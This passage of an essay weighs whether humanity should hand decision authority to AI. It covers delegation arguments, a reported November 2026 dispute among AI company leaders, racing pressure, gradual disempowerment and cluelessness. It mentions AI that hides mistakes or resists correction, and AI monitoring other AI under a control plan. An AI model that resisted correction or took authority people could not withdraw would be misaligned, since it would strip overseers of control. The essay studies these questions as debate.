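Resilience suits people who forecast badly because it doesn't require them to predict each failure. A hospital with spare staff and paper records, for example, can cope with many kinds of failure that nobody listed in advance. But resilience works only if people survive the first failure and can still change course. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend it even for potentially catastrophic risks, partly on the grounds that AI will not become vastly more powerful within a short time. They don't try to look beyond a world with AI much more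 advanced than today's. Their advice to rely less on prediction therefore still depends on predicting that society will have time to adapt.

### The case for handing over decisions

Other people think humanity should eventually give capable and trustworthy AI systems real power to decide. The delegation model supports this when the delegate is well informed and shares the principal's aims. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) describes the argument that once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational, or even unethical. Suppose a system that allocates vaccines would save 1,000 more lives a year than officials do. If officials overrule it to stay in charge, up to 1,000 more people would die each year.

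The writer Scott Alexander, quoted in *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), goes much further. If people had found an AI with godlike abilities to be fully aligned, meaning that it wanted what was good for them, he would "let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Teslo opposes this and doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was fully aligned. The philosopher Susan Schneider raised the same difficulty in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), saying that the usual ways of checking a system seem to fail when it is vastly smarter than the people checking. Alexander's condition corresponds to the step in the numerical example at which people "then know". His conclusion is reasonable if people can reach that step, but reaching it is most of the difficulty. Full alignment is also a very high bar, since Herrmann and colleagues proved that a single disagreement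 is enough to rule out delegating every possible decision.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, dislikes handing control to AI but thinks every alternative he has seen is worse or unstable, except not building superintelligent AI at all. He discusses a plan by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, in which people stay in control by using trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others and keep them too weak to endanger the world. The plan would require a cap on the speed of progress, and Mowshowitz reports that Barak does not know a good way to set one.

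People who want to govern themselves might not be satisfied with even a perfectly benevolent system. In the example, if they value self-government at more than 4, an immediate handover is a loss on average. Teslo also asks where most people's consent would come in. Even a perfect forecast of how well the system would rule would not resolve that objection.

### The dispute of November 2026

These arguments became a public quarrel among AI companies on 25 November. Mills reported in Axios, citing people familiar with internal discussions, that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report also included earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. That month he also suggested that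 democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already published a lecture against the idea, *The Silent Consensus* (2026). In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball explains that people in the industry share the consensus that AI will sideline humans because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.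 If they are right, there is no option left to preserve. But people who believe this may help bring the outcome about by not trying to prevent it.

Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei considers such automation clearly desirable in many cases and believes it will save many lives. He would still slow or stop some of it to limit job losses or to keep AI from developing more powerful AI without enough supervision. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products.

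Axios stood by its story. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is fair to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz disagrees and finds the reply consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements.

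Amodei's distinction between tasks and governing is useful, whatever he privately thinks. When a task ends, the principal can usually give the next one to somebody else. Governing has no end, and whoever governs can change the rules about who decides. In the delegation model's terms, he would grant authority over some kinds of decision but never over all of them.

Some tasks are hard to keep on one side of that line. In Conn's article, the psychologist Joshua Greene asked how anyone can give an open-ended job to a flexible machine and "delegate anything without delegating everything". An employee told to "go figure it out" understands without a list that this doesn't include breaking the law or spending all the company's money. Building the next AI system is an even harder case because, although the task has an end, it could determine how much control people have afterwards. Castro reports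 Amodei's worry that this could make AI advance faster than people can control or adapt to. The work is already well under way. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic said its AI, Claude, wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code in September. Writing code is not the same as deciding what to build, but people who no longer write the code may find it harder to judge those decisions.

### Rivals and lost benefits

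A company or country that limits its own AI systems may lose to one that doesn't. Aguirre thinks this pressure will lead people to give up control they would prefer to keep. For instance, a general may not have time to review each order if the opponent lets AI direct its forces. Amodei's remark about autonomous weapons follows the same logic.

Pressure from rivals also weakens the argument for waiting, and how much it does so depends largely on whether the first to act can stop everyone else. Suppose that while careful people wait, a reckless rival may hand control to a bad system, causing a loss of 20 for everyone. If acting first would prevent this, waiting is better only when the chance of it happening is below about 11 percent. If acting first would not stop the rival, the danger is the same either way, and waiting is better up to a chance of 75 percent.

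Aguirre doubts that it can do so safely. A country about to gain that much power would threaten all the others, some of which have nuclear weapons and might attack first. He prefers an agreement, beginning with the United States and China, that inspectors could check through the few companies able to make advanced chips. He compares this with the end of the Cold War, when both sides realized that even an unanswered nuclear attack would ruin the attacker, and then agreed to reduce their arsenals. The comparison is encouraging only if both governments believe they would lose control of their own systems, because a government that expects to stay in control still has a reason to race.

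Waiting also harms people, including those who die of diseases that a more powerful AI system might have cured. In the example, waiting stops being worthwhile once that harm reaches 4. Aguirre replies that tools under human control can provide most of the benefits. They need not provide all of them, because in the example a tool that delivered more than 40 percent of the gain with no risk of the loss would be better than handing over the decision now.

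This reply is weaker where the benefit comes from the authority itself. Waymo's cars, for example, reduce injuries only because they drive without asking a person for approval. But a city can withdraw that authority, so granting it does not require anyone to predict the distant future correctly. The hard cases are benefits that require authority nobody could later withdraw, and supporters of a handover have given few concrete examples.

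### When authority drifts

People can also lose control without deciding to give it up. Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose AI adviser gives such consistently good advice that the executive's job becomes clicking "yes, go ahead". The executive still has formal authority, but real authority has passed to the adviser. Altman described a similar worry, according to The Washington Times (2025). Society might come to rely on AI systems it couldn't understand and "veer off in a sort of strange direction" without anyone meaning harm.

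Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply the idea to whole societies. Voting and consumer choice give people some explicit control over governments and companies. People also have influence because those institutions need their work. As AI replaces human labor and thought, both kinds of influence may weaken, even if no AI system seizes power.

An ordinary limit does little to prevent a gradual handover of authority to AI, because no single step exceeds the limit. Each step may even be easy to undo on its own, though the combined change is not. Suppose ten government departments let AI take over their casework, one after another. The first could return to human caseworkers within a month by borrowing staff from the other nine. After the tenth has made the change, no department has caseworkers left to lend.

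Defenders of limits can answer that drift is gradual enough to measure. The ten departments could agree that at least two will always keep enough trained staff to teach the rest, an aggregate limit on dependence. They could also run for a week each year without AI and count what goes wrong. An auditor could test whether officials still exercise judgment by inserting some bad recommendations, as Anthropic did with its testers, and counting how many the officials reject. Mowshowitz mentions Apollo Research's proposal that AI companies report to the government how much of their own development work they have automated. Such measures cost money every year and prevent a harm that nobody can see yet, so they are easy to cut. They also work badly for decisions that people could never have made well by themselves.

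### Effects that nobody can estimate

All these arguments depend on people being able to say something about the long-term effects of their choices, which some philosophers doubt. In 2000 James Lenman described a bandit in ancient Germany who does a seemingly good deed by sparing the life of a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Almost any action may affect who is later born, and so may have enormous consequences that nobody could have estimated. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness.

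Hilary Greaves argued in 2016 that being unable to foresee an act's long-term effects is often harmless. If someone helps a stranger across the road, the delay might lead to the birth of a future tyrant, but not helping might do so just as easily. We have no reason to think either is more likely, so the two possibilities cancel out. The choice is harder when there are reasons to expect both good and bad long-term effects and no way to weigh them. Saving children from malaria, for example, may affect population growth in ways that help or harm later generations.

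Limits on AI are a difficult case of this kind. They might prevent a permanent loss of human control, but they might also let a less careful government take the lead, or leave nuclear weapons for another century in the hands of people who are prone to conflict. The arguments for and against handing decisions to AI are equally serious. Cluelessness is therefore as much a reason to doubt confident claims that limits will improve the long-term future as it is to doubt the same claims about delegation.

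One reply is that people can sometimes choose well without settling on a probability. Suppose they can say only that the chance of a good system is between 50 and 95 percent. The expected value of handing over authority now is then between −5 and 8.5, so they cannot tell whether it is positive. Waiting until they know whether the system is good is worth between 4 and 8.5, and it is at least as good as handing over now at every probability in the range. Handing over now has the higher expected value only for someone who is more than 95 percent sure that the system is good.

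The critic can answer that this argument assumes people know what would be lost by waiting and will learn what they need to know in the meantime. In a few years they may well learn whether an AI system hides its mistakes or resists correction. They are much less likely to learn how the world would look in a thousand years with or without it, and the delay will have distant effects that nobody can estimate. Option value is therefore a reason to wait for answers that research can provide, but not to wait until the distant future becomes clear.

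A principal could instead set limits for the sake of people alive now and their children, since there is better evidence about the effects on them. Some philosophers think this ignores most of what is at stake, because far more people may live in the future than are alive today. But they would need some way to estimate how each choice affects those future people before their number could be a reason to prefer either one.
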